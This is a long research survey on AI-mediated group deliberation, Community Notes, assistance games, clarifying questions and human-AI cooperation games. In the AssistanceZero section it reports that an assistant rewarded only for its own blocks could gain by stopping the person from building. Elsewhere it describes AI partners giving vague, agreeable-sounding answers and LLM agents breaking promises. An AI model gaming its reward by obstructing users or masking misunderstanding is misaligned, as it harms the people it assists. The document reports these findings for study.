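Three of the five members prefer A to both alternatives, so A wins under the Schulze method and most other rules based on rankings, even though two members strongly dislike it. A utilitarian rule, which adds up the ratings, picks B. So does a Rawlsian rule, which picks the statement whose lowest rating is highest.

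The developers tried both kinds of rule in a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues explain that such rules depend on one person's 7 meaning the same as another's, and that they may reward exaggeration. In the example, if one of A's supporters lowers their rating of B from 5 to 2, B's total falls to 22 and A wins. Under the worst-case rule, any member can reduce a statement's score to 1 by rating it 1. Rankings don't record how strongly people claim to feel, so people gain nothing by overstating a preference.

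The drawback of rankings is that a majority can defeat every compromise. For example, three people in a group of five might prefer statement A. If the AI drafts a new statement that the other two could accept, A still wins by three votes to two if the majority likes A even slightly better. How often this happens depends on how attached majorities are to their first choice, which only an experiment can show.

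### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. Majorities were fairly accommodating. In the three main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time, although the revisions gave the minority more weight. They might have preferred it simply because they saw it last, after putting in more effort. To test this, a further experiment asked all 245 participants to write critiques, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. People ranked those statements higher than the ones that didn't use the critiques.

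To estimate how much weight each side got in the statements, the researchers used a language-processing model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had an estimated weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the critiques. People's own views, however, shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%.

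In the comparison with human mediators, 75 groups of six each had one randomly chosen member act as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. This lead is modest, and the mediators were amateurs who had some training and the promise of a bonus but could not revise their statements after critiques. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

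Groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to this happening in one of every five discussions. Agreement did not change in another 75 groups, where people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation. However, the mediation may matter more than the AI. In an exploratory analysis, views converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's.

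A virtual citizens' assembly gave similar results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Different groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike real citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could easily end up with a misinformed statement.

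The groups of five in these experiments are also much smaller than an electorate. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft statements of common ground for each table, then for clusters of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, but a known weakness of voting in stages is that a minority can prevail. If a bare majority decided each stage, 216 of the 1,000 residents would be enough, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Statements that accommodate minorities would make this less likely, but the experiments did not test such a hierarchy.

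### Whether agreement is the right goal

Several critics object to the goal of producing consensus. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an AI "generator of consensus" produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues in part that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. A group split over asylum might unanimously endorse a statement calling for a fair and well-run system while disagreeing as much as before about how many people to admit. Anyone who saw only the endorsement scores would think the group had resolved some of its disagreement.

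Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design keeps participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. The participants did not set the agenda either, since a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that finding consensus without human interaction isn't deliberation at all, because deliberation also builds trust and empathy, which the experiments did not measure. The experiments can't answer this objection because they did not compare the machine with five people talking in a room. Even the groups without mediation only read each other's opinions.

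Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. They use the term for whatever people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which could be a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, which should not become binding policy on their own. They accept that people who never meet may not build trust, but consider it an open question whether that makes the proposals worse or harder to put into practice. They add that only the few who attend benefit from meeting in person, while the decision may affect many more people.

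This reply shows that similar systems could pursue other goals, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to the existing one. The developers trained the 2024 version to win endorsement, so a draft that spells out a disagreement reaches the group only if the reward model predicts that people will like it. They could instead train it on whether each side recognises its own position in the statement. The reply also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the result. Someone with a stake might write a more extreme opinion than they hold, to pull the statement in their direction.

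In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object more broadly to treating technology as the solution to democracy's problems, so better training would not satisfy them. Zaghouani takes a middle position and proposes safeguards for such systems. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, partly by redrafting the statement without a given contribution to see what changes. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and no statement would be final until people had ratified it. These safeguards have not yet been tried.

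### Several statements instead of one

Another response is to produce several statements instead of one. Fish and colleagues use a language model to produce a slate, a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in proportion to its support. In the example above, a slate of two would contain A for the three members and C for the other two, and everybody would rate their own statement 7. The slate would leave out B, the compromise. A legislature can therefore use a slate to learn what people think, but it still has to decide what to do.

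The method queries the model in two ways. A discriminative query returns an estimate of how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query returns a new statement that a given number of people in a group would like. More precisely, GEN(*S*, *r*) returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among the people in *S* is as high as possible. It therefore maximizes the highest rating in the group when *r* is 1, and the lowest rating when *r* is the size of the group.

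With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead:

1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Assign it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

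Fish and colleagues prove that the result has a property they call balanced justified representation. If a group of 20 or more people all rate their assigned statements below some level, say 5, there is no other statement that all of them would rate at or above that level. Suppose there were such a group and statement, and consider the first time the procedure set aside one of the group's members. The whole group was still available until then, so the procedure could have chosen that statement, which at least 20 people would rate 5 or higher. It must therefore have chosen a statement that all 20 people it set aside would rate at least 5. One of those people belongs to the group, which contradicts the assumption that all its members rate their assigned statements below 5.

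The proof assumes that the language model answers both kinds of question perfectly. In practice, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 with an average error of 0.93. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that step and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

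In a pilot on abortion policy, 100 US residents described their views and the system produced five statements. Three were pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the average rating was 5.31 out of 6.

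Much of that success did not depend on the procedure. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements in a single request, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and the average was 5.15. The researchers also looked for groups with a justified complaint about either slate, using the other slate's statements as alternatives. Such a group needed 20 members, but the largest they found had five for the procedure's slate and nine for the single-request slate. The procedure's main advantage is therefore that people can check its reasoning step by step, which they can't do with a single request to a chatbot.

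### Community Notes

The social network X has used another voting rule on a much larger scale. In Community Notes, contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Whether a post is false is a factual matter, but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it needs a note or what a fair note would include.

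This is known as a bridging algorithm, and in its basic form it models each rating as

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*.

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *g* is the rater's generosity, and *h* is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *v*, by the note's slant, *s*. The algorithm estimates all these numbers together from past ratings, without any data on anyone's politics, and uses a penalty to discourage large values. A note needs a high *h* to appear on X.

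Suppose four fifths of the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest have −1. The first group finds one note helpful 90% of the time, and the second group finds it helpful 10% of the time. Both groups find a second note helpful 70% of the time. The first note has higher overall approval, at 74% against 70%. But if we ignore *m*, *g* and the penalty, its ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The second note has a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks higher. Approval from a large majority is therefore not enough on its own to get a note accepted, though a single hostile rater still can't block one.

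AI systems have been able to propose Community Notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this division of labour. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total number of its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

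*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, an AI writer called Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes and are reporting on their own AI writer.

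The Community Writer is similar to the Habermas Machine. Versions of the Grok language model draft several notes, and other models predict whether raters will find them helpful and reject most of the drafts. While contributors are still rating a proposed note, another model checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw the note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time and helps explain the low share of ratings. It also means predictions of people's votes determine which notes they see and for how long, although people make the final decision on any note that appears.

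The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, which seems mostly right. If the AI's share of helpful notes was the same in September as in June, all other writers together produced about 89 helpful notes for every 100 before the launch. This decline is small compared with the overall growth, but it could mean that the AI sometimes wrote notes that people would otherwise have written.

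AI writers are not always better than people. In a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, raters found 13% of AI notes helpful and 1% unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4% of human notes. The AI submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's chance of being found helpful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that since February 2026, Grok has also drafted "Collaborative Notes" on X and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, much as the Habermas Machine revises its statements after critiques.

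### When AI systems also cast the votes

All these systems need people to write or rate, which limits how many decisions each person can take part in. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, that removes this limit by giving each user an AI representative. The representative interviews its user and keeps a written profile of their views. At regular intervals it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that the profile contains enough information. It then writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine. Habermolt counts the representatives' rankings as votes, whereas the Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings only to choose which statements people vote on.

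Users can edit their profile, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. This lets them oversee the representatives they delegate to, but there is little sign that they do. Of 91 users whose representatives had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one, despite weekly emails inviting them to check. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked, in which case they had delegated the decision without overseeing it.

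There is some evidence that the representatives make their users' opinions seem more alike than they are. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that representatives wrote without consulting their users scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The language model may be filling gaps in a profile with opinions it typically generates.

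The winning statements also tended to be vague, as critics of consensus would expect. Two AI judges rated how directly a policymaker could act on ten of them, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), and their average ratings were 2.2 and 1.5. When the researchers told a language model to write a specific statement from the same opinions, the averages rose to 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges estimated that fewer users would recognise the result as their own view. No users took part in this comparison, so it relies on the AI judges predicting users' reactions correctly.

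Correcting a profile changes only what the representative does afterwards. If the representative has already misstated someone's view in twenty discussions, that person has to find and correct each misstatement by hand, which takes longer the more discussions the representative joins.

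## Coordinating actions with a partner whose goal is uncertain

When a Habermolt representative has no information about its user's view on a topic, it can guess or it can ask. Any AI system that acts for someone has the same choice, often many times within one task. A wrong guess wastes effort or does harm, while a question takes the person's time.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this problem into a mathematical model now known as an assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The game consists of:

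- a set of situations, *s*, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next situation, given the current one and both players' actions
- a parameter *θ*, which stands for what the person wants and which the AI can't see
- a reward *R*(*s*, person's action, AI's action; *θ*), which both players receive at every step
- starting probabilities for *s* and *θ*, and a discount on later rewards.

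Both players try to maximize the expected total reward. The AI starts with a probability for each value of *θ* and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act.

Suppose a dermatologist tells an AI assistant to book a patient's follow-up. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that this means a new photograph and a 40% chance that it means a biopsy. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts the dermatologist. Booking the photograph without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the assistant's best guess has probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth 10*p* on average, so asking is better only when *p* is below 90%.

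That threshold rises when mistakes are more harmful. If a wrong booking were worth −90, acting would be worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), and asking would be better until the assistant was 99% sure. Asking is less useful when mistakes are easy to fix. If the dermatologist will notice a wrong booking and can change it with a loss of 2, acting first is worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, slightly more than asking.

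People can also show what they want through their actions. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person makes two items, and then the AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, but the AI then infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. One of each is worth only 1, but the AI then makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the AI's.

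By the same arithmetic, the person should make one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would have a reason to do so only at exactly 0.5. People who know an AI is learning from them therefore have a reason to choose less efficient actions, and an AI that assumes they always choose the most efficient one will misread them.

### What the AI assumes about the person

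An AI that expects people to teach has the opposite problem, because some people don't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns building one of two four-block shapes, one of which is an L. They have already stacked two blocks. The person's next block can go at the side or on top if they want the L, but it has to go at the side if they want the other shape.

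Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that the person wants the L, and the person puts a block at the side. A "literal" robot assumes that people act efficiently. On that assumption, someone who wanted the L would put the block there half the time, and someone who wanted the other shape would always put it there. The probability of the other shape therefore rises from 25% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. That is still less than half, so the robot completes an L. It would also complete an L if the person put the block on top, so nothing the person does at this step can produce the other shape.

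A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted the L would have made this clear by putting the block on top. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. This gives the person control, but it backfires if the person wants an L and puts the block at the side without thinking about the robot. With these numbers, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Person just acts efficiently | Person teaches |
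|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Robot that expects teaching | 62.5% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game with a shared reward, a robot that expects teaching does best with a person who teaches and worst with one who doesn't, apart from ties. They also tested this robot and a literal one, which doesn't expect teaching, on the moves of 60 people in a grid game, some of whom knew that a learner would watch them. The literal robot inferred the rewards at least as well, even from people who were trying to teach. One likely reason is that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts a robot more if it relies on teaching.

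Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching is easier to steer, however accurate its assumptions are. Both claims can be true, since one is about what a determined person could achieve and the other is about what people usually do. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their robot only in simulation, so the human data favor the literal robot for now. In the block example, a robot that could ask "L or not?" would avoid the problem with that one question.

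A question helps only if the person has an answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games represent uncertainty about which goals a person has, but not about whether the person has a consistent set of goals. A dermatologist who is still torn between a photograph and a biopsy can't tell the assistant which one they want, so asking is worth less than 9. The basic model also includes only one person, so it does not cover groups with conflicting interests.

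### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals. The AI has to plan for everything it might come to believe about the person, and the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor, which made somewhat larger games feasible.

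*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a person and an assistant play many rounds, efficient algorithms can guarantee them, over time, at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which includes working out a plan for both players, so we can infer little from it about ordinary users.

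In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave up such guarantees and trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft. The person sees the blueprint of a house but the assistant doesn't, and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

A standard trial-and-error learning method failed because most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building. AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to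 compare possible actions.

This training takes far more games than people could play, so it needs a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Those that only pursued reward built houses much faster than real people do. Those that only imitated recordings of five real players built too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning came closest to real players' pace.

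With that simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the number of actions the person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

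This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale, but the blueprint made the task easier by giving every player an exact goal. People who ask for help often don't know exactly what they want.

### Language models that ask

In conversation there isn't even a list of possible goals. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model make one up. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

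1. The model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much better its response would be after each answer.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering.
4. It asks if the result is higher than the value of acting now, and otherwise acts.

This is the booking calculation with estimated numbers. In many earlier methods, the assistant instead asks the question that would reduce uncertainty most, or keeps asking until the model's confidence is high enough. But reducing uncertainty, for example about which arm the mole is on, doesn't help if the assistant would make the same booking either way.

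In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, while the other methods asked more.

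Raising the reasoning effort of ordinary models above a low level did not have the same effect. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, these models asked very few questions and their answers did not consistently improve. The extra reasoning seemed to go into writing a better answer, not into considering whether to ask. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) similarly describes how models often make confident assumptions about a user's intent early in a conversation and fail to recover from them.

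Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the same principle in four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Weighing the benefit of a question against its burden on the user matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, without any tuning. Simple limits on the number of questions also work fairly well. In Zhang's *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), limiting customer-service agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. The burden of a question also depends on who else needs the person's help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks.

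REVOIR's users were language models, and success with simulated users may not carry over to people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model improved its scores during training, but people preferred it to the original only 51% of the time. That figure was 58% for the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages.

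Models role-playing as users write cooperative, well-organised messages, while real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Using a larger role-playing model did not help, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. The AssistanceZero experiments are consistent with this, since their best simulated people also drew on recordings of real people.

### Partners with different habits

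Partners who both know the goal still need shared conventions, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. An AI trained only with copies of itself may have settled on one side and never encountered a partner who prefers the other.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, showed how much it matters for an AI to learn about its human partner. AI systems had already beaten experts at Go and other competitive games after practising against themselves. An opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the AI there, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the AI was counting on the right move.

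In one study, agents played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a model of human play. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Another agent, trained with a model that imitated recorded human games, learned both to lead and to follow.

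In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-trained agents in three of five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because real people learned to work around the self-trained agents' rigid behavior, which the human model could not do.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with varied artificial partners. They trained 32 agents separately, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved each one at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96. Paired with a model of human play, it and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with only 4.7 when the new agent had trained with just the fully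 trained partners. In a study with 114 people, it outscored agents trained with themselves or with a human model, and people preferred it.

Training an agent with varied partners helps only if those partners differ in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this preference and added onions to the tomato soup, which made it worthless. All its training partners had pursued the highest score, so it had never trained with one that had other preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, 25 people scored higher with the resulting agent than people did with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant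 (p = 0.045).

A good score doesn't guarantee that people like their partner. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from others. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. In a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, people playing Hanabi scored about the same with a rule-based agent as with one that had learned by itself, but they clearly preferred the rule-based one. Someone choosing a partner to work with for years might reasonably give that preference more weight than the score.

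### What each partner believes about the other

None of these agents could talk, but an agent built on a language model can explain its plans and ask about its partner's. It can also keep an explicit description of what its partner seems to want, which resembles theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions. People also form an idea of what the AI is trying to do.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied both partners, using 68 people and an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each person worked with the agent in real time to make burgers in a shared kitchen. The researchers switched the agent's theory of mind on or off and varied whether messages could go both ways, one way or not at all.

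The agent's theory of mind had no significant effect on the team's score, but it helped people understand the agent and feel that the agent understood them. As with Hanabi, the score did not reflect people's experience of working with the agent. Teams that could send messages in both directions scored lower than the others, and most participants said that communicating added to their burden. They judged the agent mainly by its actions.

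This seems to conflict with the ChatBench results, where people who could converse with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But those people had time to write. In a busy kitchen, people have to stop cooking to type, so a question disrupts the work more than it would at a desk. An agent can communicate without taking any of its partner's time by stepping aside when the partner approaches the stove.

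Designers can also make the AI's intentions visible without words. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to the Overcooked screen to show where the AI will probably go next. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) instead trains a language model to anticipate how the user will reply and revise its own message accordingly. The reward combines task success with a penalty for long messages and many turns.

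Partners who work together for months might need less of this because they would develop shared habits, but there is little evidence about that. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that few examined how teams form or how they improve over the long term.

A person's understanding of the AI matters most when the AI has misunderstood something. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a puzzle in which one partner sees the target pattern and describes it to the other, who has to pick four pieces from 24 that are hard to tell apart. In earlier games where the describer could not see the other's workspace, an AI in the picking role rarely asked questions or expressed doubt. Its descriptions of the pieces it chose were often vague, sometimes just repeating the person's own ambiguous words, and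 the describers rarely corrected it. An assistant can learn what someone wants by asking or by being corrected, but a vague answer that sounds like agreement gives the person no reason to correct the assistant.

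## Mixed groups of people and AI agents in cooperation games

In the cooking and building games, both partners earned the same reward, so neither had a reason to contribute less. In many groups, members' interests conflict. For example, five clinics might all benefit from a shared set of labelled skin photographs, but each would prefer the others to do the labelling.

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Suppose five players have 10 units each and can put them into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all five. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. If one player withholds, that player ends with 26 and the others with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each member of a group gains by not contributing, but all are worse off if nobody contributes than if everyone does.

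An AI agent that always contributes its 10 units adds 4 to every other player's payoff. But a person who contributes 10 gets only 4 back, so they still gain 6 by withholding it. The AI can therefore increase cooperation beyond its own contribution only by changing what people do.

### Bots that sometimes choose at random

Groups can fail to coordinate even when nobody gains by refusing to cooperate. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game on 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, and players earned more the sooner this happened. Every network had a solution, but a player whose neighbours showed all three colours would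 clash with at least one of them whatever they chose. Sometimes a player had to choose a colour that seemed wrong given their neighbours' colours before the group could solve the network.

In most sessions, three bots took the places of three people. A bot normally chose the colour that minimised its clashes, but some bots picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Groups without bots took a median of 232 seconds, and 20 of 30 finished within the five-minute limit. When bots with 10% randomness held the three best-connected positions, the median fell to 103 seconds and 17 of 20 groups finished. Bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer, while bots with 30% randomness destabilised the whole network.

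Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only this one clearly beat people alone (p = 0.015). That would be weak evidence by itself, but a further experiment with 340 new people, who knew about the bots, gave similar solution times. As in Hanabi, better performance didn't bring higher satisfaction. People were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved. Randomness can free a group that has become stuck by accident, but it doesn't give anybody a reason to contribute in a social dilemma.

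### Signals and promises

When interests conflict, players can try to agree on a plan first. S#, an algorithm from 2018, does this in games that the same two players repeat. Its predecessor, S++, performed the most consistently of 25 algorithms against other algorithms, but it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. S# adds short messages that describe its current strategy, such as "Let's cooperate", and takes its partner's messages into account when choosing what to do next.

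Three studies of S# involved 220 people. In the third, the ability to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, because they kept their promises and seldom stopped cooperating once both were doing so.

Language models can converse more freely. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play the prisoner's dilemma. Each person played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. Some partners were people and others were language models with a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. The fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

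People cooperated as much with the fair agents as with other people, but less with the other agents. These included agents that always cooperated, even though people rated them as more trustworthy and likable than human partners. The results were similar when Wang and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a machine.

People cooperated most with the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises. The personas also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that breaking promises helps. People's expectations of each other may explain more. Participants with fair partners thought that most others would cooperate with these agents, while those with always-cooperative partners were split on whether others would reciprocate or exploit the agent. What participants expected others to do was the strongest predictor of whether they cooperated themselves.

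People sometimes cooperate with machines as much as with other people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups played a repeated public goods game with one member labelled as either human or AI. The label made no detectable difference, and average contributions were equivalent to within 5 tokens. But players saw only group totals, so they couldn't tell what the labelled member had contributed and had little reason to treat an AI member differently.

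### Changing who plays with whom

An AI can also influence a group without playing. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had people play 15 rounds of a cooperation game in networks of 16. A player who cooperated lost 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gained 0.10. After each round, a planner recommended links to add or remove, which players could accept or refuse. The AI planner had learned by trial and error with simulated players fitted to human data.

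On average, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, the rates had diverged:

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separating cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Early in the game, the AI planner often recommended linking defectors (players who don't cooperate) to cooperators, and later it recommended cutting more of these links. It also broke up nearly every link between two defectors. A typical defector therefore ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators, instead of isolated or surrounded by other defectors.

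McKee and colleagues wrote this pattern down as a simple rule. For example, the rule recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. Fourteen new groups cooperated about as much under this rule, which doesn't require a neural network, as under the AI planner. Cooperation fell under two other planners that created many links without taking players' choices into account, so the gain came from which players the AI planner connected.

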